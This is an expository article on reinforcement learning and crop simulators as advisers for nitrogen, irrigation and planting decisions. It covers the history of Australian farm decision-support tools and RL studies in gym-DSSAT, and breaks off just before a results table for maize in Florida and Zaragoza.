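# Reinforcement learning advisers for crop management and the trust of growers

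## Crop decisions, crop simulators and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the highest total reward. In crop management, the trials take place in a crop simulator, a program that uses the weather, the soil and the farmer's operations to compute how a crop grows. After many simulated seasons, the RL program has learned a rule for when to irrigate, how much fertilizer to apply or what to plant, which can be used to advise a farmer. Such a program is one type of decision support system, which is any software that advises on farm management choices, whether or not it learns.

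In 1999 an RL program learned to sow and fertilize wheat in a simulator under a limit on pollution, but it did not outperform an expert's rules, according to *gym-DSSAT* (Gautron, Padrón and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced a training environment for maize. *Reinforcement learning for crop management support* (Gautron, Maillard and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field and still found few studies and low uptake. The value of a learned adviser to a grower depends on whether its advice works in a real field, whether the grower has reason to act on it, and what goal its designers gave it.

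### The decisions and who advises on them now

*Soil Moisture Sensors for Agricultural Irrigation* (Shortridge and Porter) defines irrigation scheduling as deciding when to irrigate and how much water to apply. The aim is to prevent water stress without overwatering the crop. Most US farmers decide by looking at the crop or feeling the soil. *Methods Used in Deciding When to Irrigate*, a table from the US Department of Agriculture's statistics service (USDA NASS), gives 2023 data for 212,714 farms, which could report more than one method. About 77 percent used the condition of the crop and 40 percent the feel of the soil, while 21 percent used a personal calendar, 13 percent a soil moisture sensor, and 8 percent a commercial or government scheduling service. Only 1,627 farms, fewer than one in a hundred, used computer simulation models. Six times as many started irrigating when their neighbors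 did. *Precision Irrigation Management* (2025), a report from the US Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST), describes growing use of sensors, phone apps and simulations.

Fertilizer decisions involve more outside advice. *Factors Influencing Nitrogen Fertilizer Application Rates and Timing in Illinois* (Monaco, Paulson and Schnitkey, 2025) reports a fall 2024 online survey of 110 Illinois farmers. Most used three or four sources to set their nitrogen rate. Those who consulted only one or two relied mainly on university extension (the public advisory service of the state universities) and independent crop advisers. Retailers' recommendations, soil tests and prices mattered more to farmers who consulted more sources. About 40 percent of respondents mainly hired someone else to spread their nitrogen, usually a local retailer or cooperative, so on many farms the business that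 sells the fertilizer also applies it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a new software adviser would be one source of advice among several.

Planting decisions are which crop and variety to grow and when to sow. Seed suppliers, crop consultants and extension staff advise farmers on these decisions, and farmers also draw on their own record of what has done well on the land.

Each of these decisions is a series of choices, and the farmer makes each one before knowing the weather that will determine whether it was right. Nitrogen is the clearest example. A crop's need for it changes as the crop grows, and maize takes up more around silking, when the ears flower. Fertilizer needs some rain and warmth after spreading before the plants can use it, but heavy rain can wash it away. Applying it all before planting saves trips across the field but risks losses in a wet spring. Holding some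 back lets the farmer respond to the season, though the soil may then be too wet to drive on. The Illinois farmers differed on timing. Together they applied about 29 percent of their nitrogen in the fall, 43 percent in spring up to and during planting, and 27 percent afterwards. Weather forecasts offer limited help because they are highly uncertain more than a month ahead.

Irrigation decisions have the same structure on a shorter cycle. Water applied today fills space in the soil that tomorrow's rain could have filled, and if a farm has a fixed allowance for the season, water used in June is not available in August. Planting decisions have effects across years, because this year's crop changes the nitrogen, water and disease conditions for the next.

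### What a crop simulator computes

DSSAT, which agronomists have developed over more than three decades, is among the best-known crop simulators and covers 42 crops, including maize. Other simulators include WOFOST and Cycles. The user enters the soil's properties, the crop variety, the management plan and the starting amounts of water and nitrogen, and the program simulates the season one day at a time.

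For each day it reads the temperature, sunlight and rain. It adds the day's warmth to a running total, and when the total passes set thresholds the crop moves to its next growth stage. It updates the water in the soil with a simple account:

water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − runoff − drainage − evaporation − uptake by the crop

The simulator uses leaf area and sunlight to compute how much the crop could grow, and scales that growth down if the soil cannot meet the crop's demand for water or nitrogen. It divides the new growth among roots, leaves, stems and grain according to the growth stage. It also tracks soil nitrogen. Decaying organic matter and fertilizer add nitrogen, the crop takes it up, and draining water carries some of it below the roots. Each day's results are the starting point for the next, and the run ends when the crop matures or fails.

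Crop simulators can compare management plans that nobody could test side by side in a field. For example, *Climate change impacts on crop yield, soil water balance and nitrate leaching* simulated different nitrogen rates at two Canadian sites. At the Ontario site, simulated maize yield rose steeply up to 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare and levelled off between 150 and 300 kg. At the Saskatchewan site, raising the nitrogen rate on wheat from 0–50 kg to 50–100 kg per hectare roughly doubled the simulated loss of nitrogen in draining water, from 8–13 kg to 16–21 kg per hectare.

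For RL, a simulator must also supply many different seasons. DSSAT includes a weather generator that produces random daily weather resembling the local record. The rest of DSSAT is deterministic, so the same management and weather always give the same harvest. Two real fields would rarely agree so exactly. The difference between how a learned rule performs in the simulator and on a real field is called the simulator-to-field gap.

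### How a program learns to manage a crop

RL researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next: the size of the crop, the water and nitrogen at each depth of soil, the growth stage. An *action* is what the farmer does that day, such as applying 40 kg of nitrogen, or nothing. The simulator then moves to a new state, partly at random because of the weather, and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The formula behind that number is the reward function, and its designers can build it from yield, profit, nitrogen uptake, pollution or some mixture. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the program observes into an action. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected total reward over the season:

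total reward = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r₍T−1₎

where r₀ is the reward on the first decision day and T is the number of decisions.

No farmer knows the full state of a field. An *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives, such as the growth stage, recent rain and the fertilizer applied so far. When it lacks important variables, the problem is partially observed. Gautron, Padrón and colleagues restricted their program to variables that someone could realistically measure or estimate on a farm, because a policy that relies on the exact nitrate content of every soil layer would be useless outside the simulator.

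The total reward matters more than the reward on any one day. Fertilizer costs money immediately but pays off only at harvest, so a program that counted only one day's reward would never recommend it. Many RL methods account for later rewards by estimating the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

The two most common training algorithms in this field are DQN and PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the Q-value of every available action. Suppose the network predicts a total of 100 for applying 40 kg today. The simulator returns a reward of −40 for the cost, and the network's highest prediction from the next day's state is 150. These add up to 110, so training moves the estimate from 100 towards 110. After many such updates, the estimates for earlier decisions reflect the value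 of the harvest they lead to. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. During training the program also tries random actions, so that it does not settle on one policy too early. DQN needs a fixed list of actions, such as 0, 20 or 40 kg.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly. Its network gives a probability for each action, and a second estimate predicts how well the season should go from the current state. After a batch of simulated seasons, the algorithm makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. It limits how far one batch can shift these probabilities, commonly to about 20 percent of their old values, so that a few lucky seasons do not overturn a working policy. PPO can also choose from a continuous range of amounts. Neither algorithm is the obvious choice for crops. *NDRL*, a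 paper on cotton (Xu, 2025), reports that one comparison on joint water and nitrogen management favored DQN.

### Where nitrogen goes

The crop takes up part of the nitrogen in fertilizer, and the harvest removes much of that. Some stays in the soil, largely bound in organic matter. Soil bacteria turn ammonium into nitrate, which dissolves easily, and water draining through the soil leaches it into groundwater and rivers. The rest escapes to the air as ammonia, harmless nitrogen gas, or nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas.

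Researchers measure how much fertilizer nitrogen is taken up by the crop, stays in the soil or is lost by labeling the fertilizer with a rare form of nitrogen and tracing it. In a pot experiment in *Contribution and fate of maize residue-15N and urea-15N*, wheat took up 36 percent of the labeled urea in the first season, 28 percent stayed in the pots and 36 percent went into the air. None was lost to leaching because the pots could not leak. In field plots cited in the same paper, the crop took up 25–41 percent, 37–43 percent stayed in the soil and 16–38 percent was lost. *Global nitrogen budgets in cereals* estimates that maize, rice and wheat worldwide take up 47 percent of fertilizer nitrogen in the year it is applied.

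*Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty* (Palmero, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) cites higher nitrogen losses, of 50 to 70 percent. Estimates probably disagree largely because they cover different lengths of time. Nitrogen still in the soil after one season does not count as lost, but if the soil's total nitrogen stays steady over decades, whatever the crop does not recover must eventually leave.

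Two measures summarize this without anyone having to trace a molecule:

nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) = nitrogen removed in the harvested grain ÷ nitrogen supplied

nitrogen surplus = nitrogen supplied − nitrogen removed in the grain, in kg per hectare

The nitrogen supply should include fertilizer, manure, nitrogen fixed by legumes and nitrogen deposited from the air. The surplus equals the losses plus any increase in the nitrogen stored in the soil, so it measures potential rather than actual pollution.

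NUE can be too high. Above 100 percent, the harvest removes more nitrogen than the farmer supplies and depletes the soil's reserves (soil mining). In *Nitrogen Use Efficiency (NUE)*, Oenema, Brentrup and colleagues (2015), a European expert panel convened by the fertilizer industry's association, suggested a range of 50 to 90 percent for a typical cropping system, with a nitrogen surplus below 80 kg per hectare and at least 80 kg per hectare removed in the harvest. They set the ceiling below 100 percent because some loss is unavoidable. They called the limits tentative and dependent on soil and climate, and added that drawing down a very fertile soil can be good practice for a time. Eurostat's *Agri-environmental indicator* (2021) also treats values close to or above 100 percent as a sign of possible soil depletion.

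Besides nitrogen, soil health includes structure, acidity, salt content, other nutrients such as phosphorus and potassium, the depth of topsoil left after erosion, and organic carbon, which helps soil hold water and feeds the organisms in it. Improving one of these can worsen another. Under maize in the US Midwest, fertilizing either above or below the rate that maximizes yield may slow the storage of organic carbon, according to *Maximum soil organic carbon storage in Midwest U.S. cropping systems*. A fertilizer cut that reduces leaching might therefore also reduce carbon storage, although Palmero and colleagues think this unlikely for cuts of 12 to 16 percent, because such cuts barely change yields. A reward function that contains only yield and fertilizer leaves out these other aspects of soil health.

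### A worked example

Suppose that the yield of a field, in kg per hectare, depends on the nitrogen rate N, also in kg per hectare, as follows:

yield = 5,000 + 40N − 0.1N²

The first 5,000 kg grow on nitrogen already in the soil. The first kilogram of fertilizer adds about 40 kg of grain, and each further kilogram adds a little less. Grain sells at 0.20 euros per kg and nitrogen costs 1 euro per kg. Leaving out all other costs, which do not change with N:

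profit = 0.20 × yield − N = 1,000 + 7N − 0.02N²

Yield peaks where one more kilogram of nitrogen adds no grain, so 40 − 0.2N = 0 and N = 200. Profit peaks at the economic optimum rate, where one more kilogram adds grain worth exactly what the nitrogen costs, so 7 − 0.04N = 0 and N = 175. A charge of 1 euro per kilogram of nitrogen applied, representing the damage pollution does to other people, changes the condition to 6 − 0.04N = 0 and lowers the best rate to 150.

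The table also lists nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) and nitrogen surplus, assuming that grain contains 1.5 percent nitrogen and that fertilizer is the only nitrogen input. The fertilizer rate in the last row is low enough to deplete the soil's nitrogen.

| Goal | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Farm profit (€/ha) | Profit less charge (€/ha) | NUE | Surplus (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
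| Highest yield | 200 | 9,000 | 1,600.00 | 1,400.00 | 68% | 65 |
| Highest profit | 175 | 8,938 | 1,612.50 | 1,437.50 | 77% | 41 |
| Highest profit less charge | 150 | 8,750 | 1,600.00 | 1,450.00 | 88% | 19 |
| None (low rate) | 100 | 8,000 | 1,500.00 | 1,400.00 | 120% | −20 |

The numbers are invented but not far from real ones. In US Corn Belt trials that Palmero and colleagues analyzed, the yield-maximizing rate averaged 198 kg per hectare and the profit-maximizing rate 180. They cite other studies that place the best rate for society 28 to 70 kg below the farmer's optimum, a somewhat larger gap than the 25 kg here. The charge is also plausible. They value the damage from leached nitrogen at 18.54 dollars per kg, and in their three example fields, cutting fertilizer by 1 kg prevented roughly 0.08 kg of leaching, so the damage is about 1.40 dollars per kilogram applied.

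Every row has the same field, prices and yield curve, but a perfect optimizer would recommend 200, 175 or 150 depending on the objective it was maximizing. A better algorithm would not fix this, because if it were trained on yield alone it would only arrive at 200 more reliably. The farmer would not see the problem in the accounts either, because profit is the same at 150 and 200, even though the surplus is more than three times as large at 200.

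The farmer also stands to gain little from finding the exact optimum. Profit falls short of its maximum by 0.02 × (N − 175)² euros, so missing the optimum by 10 kg costs 2 euros per hectare and missing it by 25 kg costs 12.50. Any rate from about 112 to 238 kg earns within 5 percent of the maximum. Real response curves are often this flat. The Australian economist David Pannell gives the example of lime on acid soil in *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2006). The best rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earned within 5 percent of the maximum. In *Flat Earth Economics*, Pannell (2006) concluded that optimization is sometimes of limited practical use in decision support.

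Farmers may apply more nitrogen than advisers recommend because the profit curve is flat, as Mitchell (2020) suggests in *The More-On Principle*. Whatever a farmer's reason for adding another 25 kg, the lost profit is too small to discourage it. Palmero and colleagues instead describe the extra nitrogen as insurance, so that the crop can make the most of a good year. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the field evidence collected in Pannell Discussions' *Risk aversion and fertiliser decisions*, which shows that more nitrogen makes profit slightly more variable and that realistic risk aversion should change the best rate by less than 1 kg per hectare.

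Some advice can still be valuable. In the example, a farmer who used no nitrogen would gain 612.50 euros per hectare by moving to the optimum. The optimum also varies by field and year. In three sets of US maize trials, *A new perspective when examining maize fertilizer nitrogen use efficiency, incrementally* found that the highest economic optimum rate exceeded the lowest by 110, 146 and 202 kg per hectare. On the curve above, an error of 100 kg costs 200 euros per hectare, whereas correcting 180 kg to 175 kg saves only 50 cents. An adviser is therefore worth paying for if it can tell in time that this year's optimum is 100 kg away from the usual rate. Timing can also matter more than the total, especially for water, since a dry spell while maize is flowering can cut the harvest severely.

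## Australian grain growers and the FARMSCAPE simulations

Grain and cotton growers in eastern Australia farm under very unreliable rainfall, so the best decision changes greatly from year to year. Scientists there have offered them advice from computer programs since about 1980. None of these programs learned by trial and error, but their developers published long records of who used them and what happened when use fell.

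### SIRATAC and the cotton growers

SIRATAC was an online program that recommended insect control for irrigated cotton based on samples from each block of the crop, according to a summary published by CRDC, the cotton industry's research corporation. Siratac Ltd ran the program, at first with industry money and from 1983 on its own income. Larsen's paper from inside the company, *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments*, reports that the area under the system grew from 1,100 hectares in 1980 to 48,000 in 1985, fell to 32,000 the next year and recovered to 51,000 in 1987. About a quarter of the industry was then using SIRATAC, and 35 percent had used it at some time, so nearly three in ten of those who had tried it had stopped.

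Larsen's paper gives two possible reasons. Growers complained that handling and entering the data was complex and slow, and the company responded with a hand-held terminal for the field. Larsen also thought that the industry had thoroughly absorbed SIRATAC's principles of pest management, and conceded that growers with long experience might do just as well without the system.

In *SIRATAC* (1989), Macadem, Russell and colleagues investigated the system's "poor adoption rate". SIRATAC did not last. Carberry, Bange and colleagues recount in *Farming systems models* that two similar American cotton programs did not last either, despite heavy public investment. Parts of SIRATAC survived in a successor, CottonLOGIC, which about one in five Australian cotton growers and consultants actively used in 2002. Because CottonLOGIC was free, that figure is weak evidence of what growers would pay for such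 advice. *SIRATAC and CottonLOGIC* (2002), a review of two decades of these programs, found general agreement that they had influenced how growers managed their crops.

### FARMSCAPE, step by step

In 1992 R. L. McCown and other scientists, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, began testing whether grain growers in the country's northeast would value a crop simulator if someone else ran it for them, to simulate their own land and answer their own questions. The project was called FARMSCAPE, short for Farmers', Advisers' and Researchers' Monitoring, Simulation, Communication And Performance Evaluation. It used the simulator APSIM, which carries soil conditions over from one crop to the next and can therefore simulate whole rotations.

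*The FARMSCAPE approach to farming systems research* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 1998) describes how the work went. A farmer, the farmer's adviser and the researchers first agreed on a problem to study, usually in a crop the farmer was growing anyway. They then took soil samples from the whole root zone of the paddock (the Australian word for a field) and measured the water and nitrogen in them. To find out how much water the soil could hold, they ponded water on a small area until the soil was full, because rain there seldom fills it completely. Farmers came to call this capacity the size of the bucket.

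Farmers liked soil monitoring more than any other part of the fieldwork. They were much less interested in the simulator at first, and typically replied, "I can't see how it can help me". Their interest grew when they wondered how far they could trust the result of a single trial in such a variable climate. The researchers offered to repeat the trial in the simulator with last year's weather, but first they simulated the trial that had just ended and compared the result with the real crop. Most farmers would not go further until this comparison satisfied them.

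The central step was a discussion, usually at the farmer's kitchen table. Farmers asked "what if" questions about sowing dates, fertilizer or crop choice, and the researchers simulated each option on the spot using decades of local rainfall records. One answer often led to another question. Afterwards the farmers made their own plans, and an independent interviewer followed some of them over several years to see what had changed. The farmers also corrected the simulator, mainly by explaining the rules they actually used to manage their crops.

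Carberry and colleagues describe Jamie Grant, who farmed without irrigation near Dalby in Queensland. Grant wanted to plant maize, but the ground stayed wet until mid-October, and by then it seemed too late. The researchers ran APSIM with the farm's soil moisture and the current Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure across the Pacific that helps to forecast Australian rainfall. In the simulations, later planting gave higher yields until the end of October. Grant planted and harvested more than 7.5 tonnes per hectare, although one good harvest does not prove the simulator right. He said that the simulations had changed the whole decision.

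A group of farmers in the same district later wondered whether to add lucerne, a deep-rooted fodder legume, to their rotations. They were especially interested in its effects on soil structure and water storage. In 100-year simulations, a short lucerne rotation had a lower gross margin (income minus the direct costs of the crop) than equivalent rotations without it. The gross margin did not include the effect on soil structure, because field trials had yet to measure it, so a farmer who chose by gross margin alone would have ignored one of the main reasons for considering lucerne.

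FARMSCAPE eventually worked with more than 230 farmers in 28 groups and with 15 advisers, according to a review of CSIRO's impact. McCown and colleagues reported that the number of laboratory tests for nitrate deep in the soil had risen exponentially over six years, and that some farmers were building their own hydraulic sampling rigs. This is better evidence of influence than praise in a questionnaire, since sampling takes money and effort, but it does not show that profits rose. The project also took a lot of the scientists' time, and in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers*, Hochman, van Rees and colleagues (2009) called such intensive work economically unsustainable.

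### Yield Prophet

The researchers tried two cheaper ways to deliver simulations. From 1999, they trained agronomists from four agricultural companies to run APSIM for clients. They also worked with the Birchip Cropping Group, a farming group in Victoria, to create a subscription service called Yield Prophet. The service first sent reports by fax and moved to the web in 2004.

*Yield Prophet*, by Hunt, van Rees and colleagues, describes how the service works. Before sowing, a subscriber has the soil tested at four depths down to one meter, and selects the nearest suitable weather station and a soil type from a library. During the season, the subscriber enters rainfall, fertilizer and irrigation. APSIM simulates the crop up to the present day, then finishes the season 100 times, once with the weather from each of the past 100 years. If 70 of those simulations yield at least 3 tonnes per hectare,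 the report gives a 70 percent chance of reaching 3 tonnes. The range of simulated yields narrows as harvest approaches. Subscribers can also compare up to three options, such as different nitrogen rates.

In 2005, 236 growers and 38 consultants subscribed. Together with a few extension officers and grower groups, they ran 6,813 reports on 338 paddocks, or about 20 per paddock. Demand peaked in August and September, when most of them were deciding whether to spread more nitrogen on the growing crop. They also used the forecasts to plan irrigation, sell grain ahead of harvest and arrange storage and insurance. One grower told Western Australia's agriculture department that the main benefits were predicting yields and gauging soil moisture.

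The CSIRO impact review gives figures for six years, with a slightly different count of fields for 2005:

| Year | Fields | Consultants | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 2003 | 29 | 1 | 260 |
| 2004 | 50 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 2005 | 356 | 37 | 6,800 |
| 2006 | 550 | 37 | 8,300 |
| 2007 | 558 | 50 | 9,200 |

The jump in 2005 came when the service expanded from one district to all the main grain regions. Two years later, the number of fields had almost stopped growing. According to the impact review, farmers' adoption of APSIM remained low, and most of its value came from researchers, who used it to find better practices and pass them on. Yield Prophet has nevertheless survived, and CSIRO's *Yield Prophet* page also offers a free, simpler version for newcomers. BCG's *Make better decisions with Yield Prophet* presents the service as one objective source to consult, not a complete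 answer.

The simulator's accuracy depended heavily on the soil data. In 2005, 49 percent of simulated yields fell within half a tonne per hectare of the real harvest, compared with 68 percent in paddocks with suitable soil measurements. Some of the gap between simulated and real yields therefore probably came from poor information about the field, which subscribers could improve only by paying for more measurements.

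### Why most farmers left the software alone

*An ecology of a DSS* (Hayman and Easdown, 2002) found that at most 250 of an estimated 4,500 grain farmers with computers directly used WHEATMAN, a program for winter cropping decisions in the same northeastern region. Developers of such programs first blamed low use on a shortage of computers, and later on a failure to consult farmers. WHEATMAN's history counts against both explanations, because the share of grain farms with computers rose from 5 to 75 percent over its 15 years, and farmers and extension agronomists helped with the design from early on. Hayman and Easdown concluded that the main limit on its use was how farmers saw the cropping decisions.

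*In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*, by McCown, Hochman and Carberry, argues that developers treated intuition as a poor substitute for calculation and expected farmers to welcome something better. But a farmer has to live with the consequences of a decision and will not hand it over to someone else's model. The paper quotes Arie de Geus, a former Shell manager, who held that people "trust only their own understanding of their world". On this view, a program can help only by changing that understanding, which is what the kitchen-table sessions were meant to do.

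The same paper adds a more practical reason. In an ordinary season, experienced farmers run most of the farm by habit, which works well enough that a new program is not worth the trouble. As one farmer put it, "You need a doctor when you are sick". Farmers do look for help when something goes wrong or a new opportunity appears, but this happens in a different part of the farm each time. Any single program is therefore useful only now and then, which discourages farmers from learning to use it.

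This diagnosis is based on long experience and management theory, not on an experiment that gave some farmers recommendations and others simulations. Farmers also had more reason than usual to want FARMSCAPE's help, because its early years were unusually dry and unirrigated cotton was new to the region. A similar project might have attracted less interest under more ordinary conditions.

Hochman and Carberry (2011), in *Emerging consensus on desirable characteristics of tools to support farmers' management*, turned the Australian experience into a list of recommendations. They tested it on 23 people who researched, developed, delivered or funded such tools, so it records what professionals thought farmers needed, not what farmers said they wanted. In order of support, the recommendations were:

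1. Plan how to deliver the tool after the first funding ends.
2. Embed it in a network of farmers, consultants and researchers.
3. Commit enough people with the right skills.
4. Educate farmers' intuition instead of replacing it with optimized recommendations.
5. Let users try options that meet their needs instead of presenting one "optimised" solution.
6. Keep testing and improving the underlying science.
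7. Do not start without market information and a delivery plan.

Most respondents nevertheless resisted commercial delivery, while Hochman and Carberry thought that public money for delivery was highly unlikely.

The fourth and fifth recommendations fit poorly with RL, which usually produces an optimized recommendation. Gautron and colleagues consider the focus on action a strength and suggest that RL could answer some of the criticisms of older decision support. The two positions are compatible, because DQN's estimates for the different actions could show farmers how their own choice compares with the recommended one. Hochman and colleagues also noted that managers usually look for an option that is good enough, which is sensible when profit changes little near the optimum.

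### Did farmers learn what they needed and leave?

If a simulator succeeds in teaching farmers to make better decisions on their own, they should use it less. Parton and Long (2013) expressed this idea in the subtitle of *Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, "where success is failure of continued use". Reviewing the Australian work in *The Cumulative Tradition of Decision Support Systems Research*, Ingram (2022) cites them for the observation that users stopped once they had "learnt the principles".

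*Farmers use intuition to reinvent analytic decision support* (2012) provides the most detailed evidence, drawn from interviews that McCown's team recorded over many years. FARMSCAPE farmers took up soil water measurement enthusiastically but had almost entirely abandoned it ten years later. They still thought of the soil as a bucket, but now used various shortcuts to judge how much water it held. They had treated simulated yield forecasts as a kind of game for working out rules they could apply later, whereas the researchers had expected them to use the forecasts for decisions in a particular season. Farmers still saw a use for the simulator in unusual planting situations.

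McCown, Hochman and Carberry quote one such rule from a farmer who wanted at least 60 to 70 cm of moist soil before planting sorghum, and more before planting cotton. The farmer found 30 cm and decided to wait, although the neighbors were already fertilizing and plowing. The farmer could apply this rule without a computer, but had learned from the simulations the idea behind it, that water stored in the soil can carry a crop through dry weather.

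The interviews support the learning explanation, because farmers who had simply lost interest would be less likely to keep the idea and build rules on it. They are weaker evidence that farmers chose to give up the simulator, because the project ended their access to it. Soil measurement is a better test of whether they chose to stop, because farmers had built or borrowed coring rigs and bought ovens and balances, so they could have continued. But taking and drying soil cores is hard work, and a farmer might switch to a shortcut just to avoid it. The interviews also do not establish that the shortcuts led to decisions as good as those made with measurements and simulations.

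Most farmers never used these programs, so they cannot have stopped because they had learned all they needed from them. Some may have learned from the programs indirectly, since Hayman and Easdown found that WHEATMAN had shaped how many advisers thought about winter crops. The rest were more likely deterred by cost and effort, including slow data entry in SIRATAC, soil tests for Yield Prophet, and the time needed to learn any new program.

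The two explanations can both be true of the same farmer. Running another simulation makes sense only if the expected gain is worth more than the money and time it takes. A farmer who has learned enough to guess the answer gains less, and even a modest demand on money or time is then enough to make them stop. Researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from total user numbers. They would need to follow individual users to see whether those who stopped had changed how they farmed, and whether the change lasted. Larsen's figures for SIRATAC, for example, show that some growers left but not what they did next.

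McCown, Hochman and Carberry expected farmers to need simulation again whenever something seriously disrupted their usual practice. It is hard to build a business on such occasional demand, because the provider must maintain soil data, software and trained staff through ordinary years, when few farmers need them.

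## Maize nitrogen and irrigation policies trained in the DSSAT simulator

Farmers and advisers chose which options to simulate in FARMSCAPE and Yield Prophet, whereas in RL research the program chooses them. Much of the RL research on maize uses gym-DSSAT, the training environment that Gautron and colleagues built around the DSSAT simulator. Two of the studies report profits 45 to 67 percent above standard practice. Most of that gain came from saving irrigation water in a single year, and the program had already trained on that year's weather.

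### Turning DSSAT into a daily decision game

DSSAT is a large Fortran program that requires the user to enter the whole management plan before a run starts. An RL program, however, needs data on the field each day before choosing an action.

Gautron and colleagues built gym-DSSAT by adding a few commands to DSSAT's daily loop. On each simulated day, the modified simulator pauses and sends selected variables to a separate Python program. It waits for an action, writes it into its own memory and continues to the next day. Given the same inputs, the modified simulator produces the same results as the original. The "gym" in the name refers to a standard format for RL environments, which lets researchers use any common algorithm. CropGym, an earlier environment for winter wheat, uses the same format with weekly decisions.

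The default task reproduces a maize experiment from 1982 at the University of Florida's farm in Gainesville. The simulation starts about a month before planting, so the weather has already altered the soil's water and nitrate by the time the crop goes in. A season lasts about 160 days, and on each day the program can apply up to 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare and 50 mm of water. In the version of the task with nitrogen only, the reward is:

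reward = nitrogen taken up by the crop that day − 0.5 × nitrogen applied

The designers left prices out because fertilizer and pumping costs change with the price of energy.

They trained a PPO policy on this task and tested it on 1,000 generated seasons not used in training. The fixed schedule from the original experiment applied 116 kg of nitrogen in three doses, while PPO applied 83 kg in about six. PPO's average yield was slightly lower, at 3,463 kg per hectare against 3,687, but each kilogram of nitrogen it applied added 28 kg of grain, compared with 22 under the fixed schedule. Leaching was almost the same (18.3 and 18.0 kg). Even with no fertilizer, 15.9 kg leached, so most of the loss came from nitrogen already in the soil.

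PPO earned a higher reward than the fixed schedule. At the grain and fertilizer prices in the later studies below, however, the fixed schedule would have made about 9 dollars more per hectare, even before counting the cost of PPO's extra trips across the field.

### One training season, step by step

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used DQN to manage nitrogen and irrigation together. One of their training seasons runs as follows:

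1. The simulator resets to its starting date and sends the network 28 variables describing the weather, the crop and the soil.
2. The network estimates the Q-value of 25 possible actions. Each combines a nitrogen dose of 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kg per hectare with 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 mm of water.
3. The program takes the action with the highest estimate or, some of the time, a random one.
4. DSSAT simulates the day and returns the new state and the reward. Nitrogen costs 0.79 dollars per kg and water 1.10 dollars per mm on each hectare, so applying 40 kg and 6 mm gives a reward of −38.20.
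5. The program stores what happened and adjusts the network using random batches of stored days.
6. When the crop matures, the reward includes 0.158 dollars for each kilogram of grain, and a new season begins.

One of the trained policies harvested 10,852 kg per hectare with 200 kg of nitrogen and 120 mm of water, so its total was:

0.158 × 10,852 − 0.79 × 200 − 1.10 × 120 = 1,425 dollars per hectare

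In the first training seasons, the program picks one of the five nitrogen doses at random every day. This adds up to more than 12,000 kg per hectare in a season, which would be absurd on a real farm. The program needs hundreds of seasons to learn that doing nothing is the right choice on most days.

The training also includes a discount factor, which multiplies a future reward by 0.99 for each day of delay. At 100 days before harvest, a dollar of grain therefore counts as 37 cents when weighed against a dollar spent on fertilizer that day. This discount rate is far higher than any interest rate a farmer faces. As a result, the network is trained on a slightly different goal from the undiscounted profit that the researchers report, one that favors spending less early in the season.

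The number of training seasons matters because nobody could run that many in a real field. Gautron and colleagues describe training PPO for a million seasons in about an hour and a half on a laptop. At their reported speed of 2.56 milliseconds per simulated day, a million seasons would take about 14 hours, even with the work split perfectly across the laptop's eight cores. A million days, or roughly 6,400 seasons, fits the reported time better.

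### Nitrogen alone in Iowa and Florida

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, published early results from gym-DSSAT. They trained DQN on unirrigated maize at Ames, Iowa, with 1999 conditions, and at Gainesville with 1982 conditions. Florida maize normally needs irrigation, so they treated the second case as a severe drought. Their reward was:

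reward = 0.1 × (crop weight at harvest − nitrogen applied − nitrogen leached) − penalty for exceeding a nitrogen limit

Crop weight here means the weight of everything above ground, including stems and leaves, so these results do not show how much grain the crops produced under the policies. The baselines applied all the nitrogen in one dose when the plants had five leaves.

In Iowa, the policy applied 240 kg of nitrogen in five or six doses and yielded 21,712 kg of crop per hectare. The best baseline yielded almost the same amount with 280 kg. The 40 kg saving is useful, but the reward rose by only 0.2 percent. Leaching was about 0.1 kg under every policy, so the leaching term in the reward had no practical effect. The researchers also tried soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages a policy to keep some randomness while it trains. The SAC policy used 200 kg and earned nearly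 the same reward.

The improvement in Florida was much larger. The policy applied 80 kg in a single dose and grew 6,311 kg of crop, compared with 4,673 kg for a baseline that used the same amount. It also cut leaching from 65 to 33 kg. Since the total applied was the same, the whole improvement came from choosing a better day. But Wu and colleagues trained and tested the policy on one fixed weather record, so over as many as 1,200 repetitions it could learn which day was best in that season, which a farmer cannot know in advance. The researchers acknowledged this and planned to vary the weather in later work.

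They also tested two practical restrictions. When the policy could fertilize only once every ten days, its reward dropped just below that of the best baseline in Iowa but stayed ahead in Florida. When it received only 10 of the 28 variables, its reward fell by 30 percent in Florida, to about the level of the weakest baseline, and by 4 percent in Iowa, to below all three baselines.

### Nitrogen and irrigation together

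Tao and colleagues kept the Florida site, now with irrigation, and added Zaragoza, Spain, with 1995 conditions. The Florida baseline followed a university production guide, with 360 kg of nitrogen in four doses and an inch of water every ten days at first and every three days near the end. The Zaragoza baseline, which came from surveys of local farmers, applied 250 kg of nitrogen in three doses and 16 mm of water every third day.

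The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five reward functions. The first was profit at the prices above. The next three were profit with free water, with free nitrogen and with nitrogen at double the price. The fifth gave 0.2 points per kg of grain and subtracted 1 point per kg of nitrogen, 1 per mm of water and 5 per kg of leached nitrogen. The table shows the Florida results and the main comparison for Zaragoza, with profit always calculated at the original prices.

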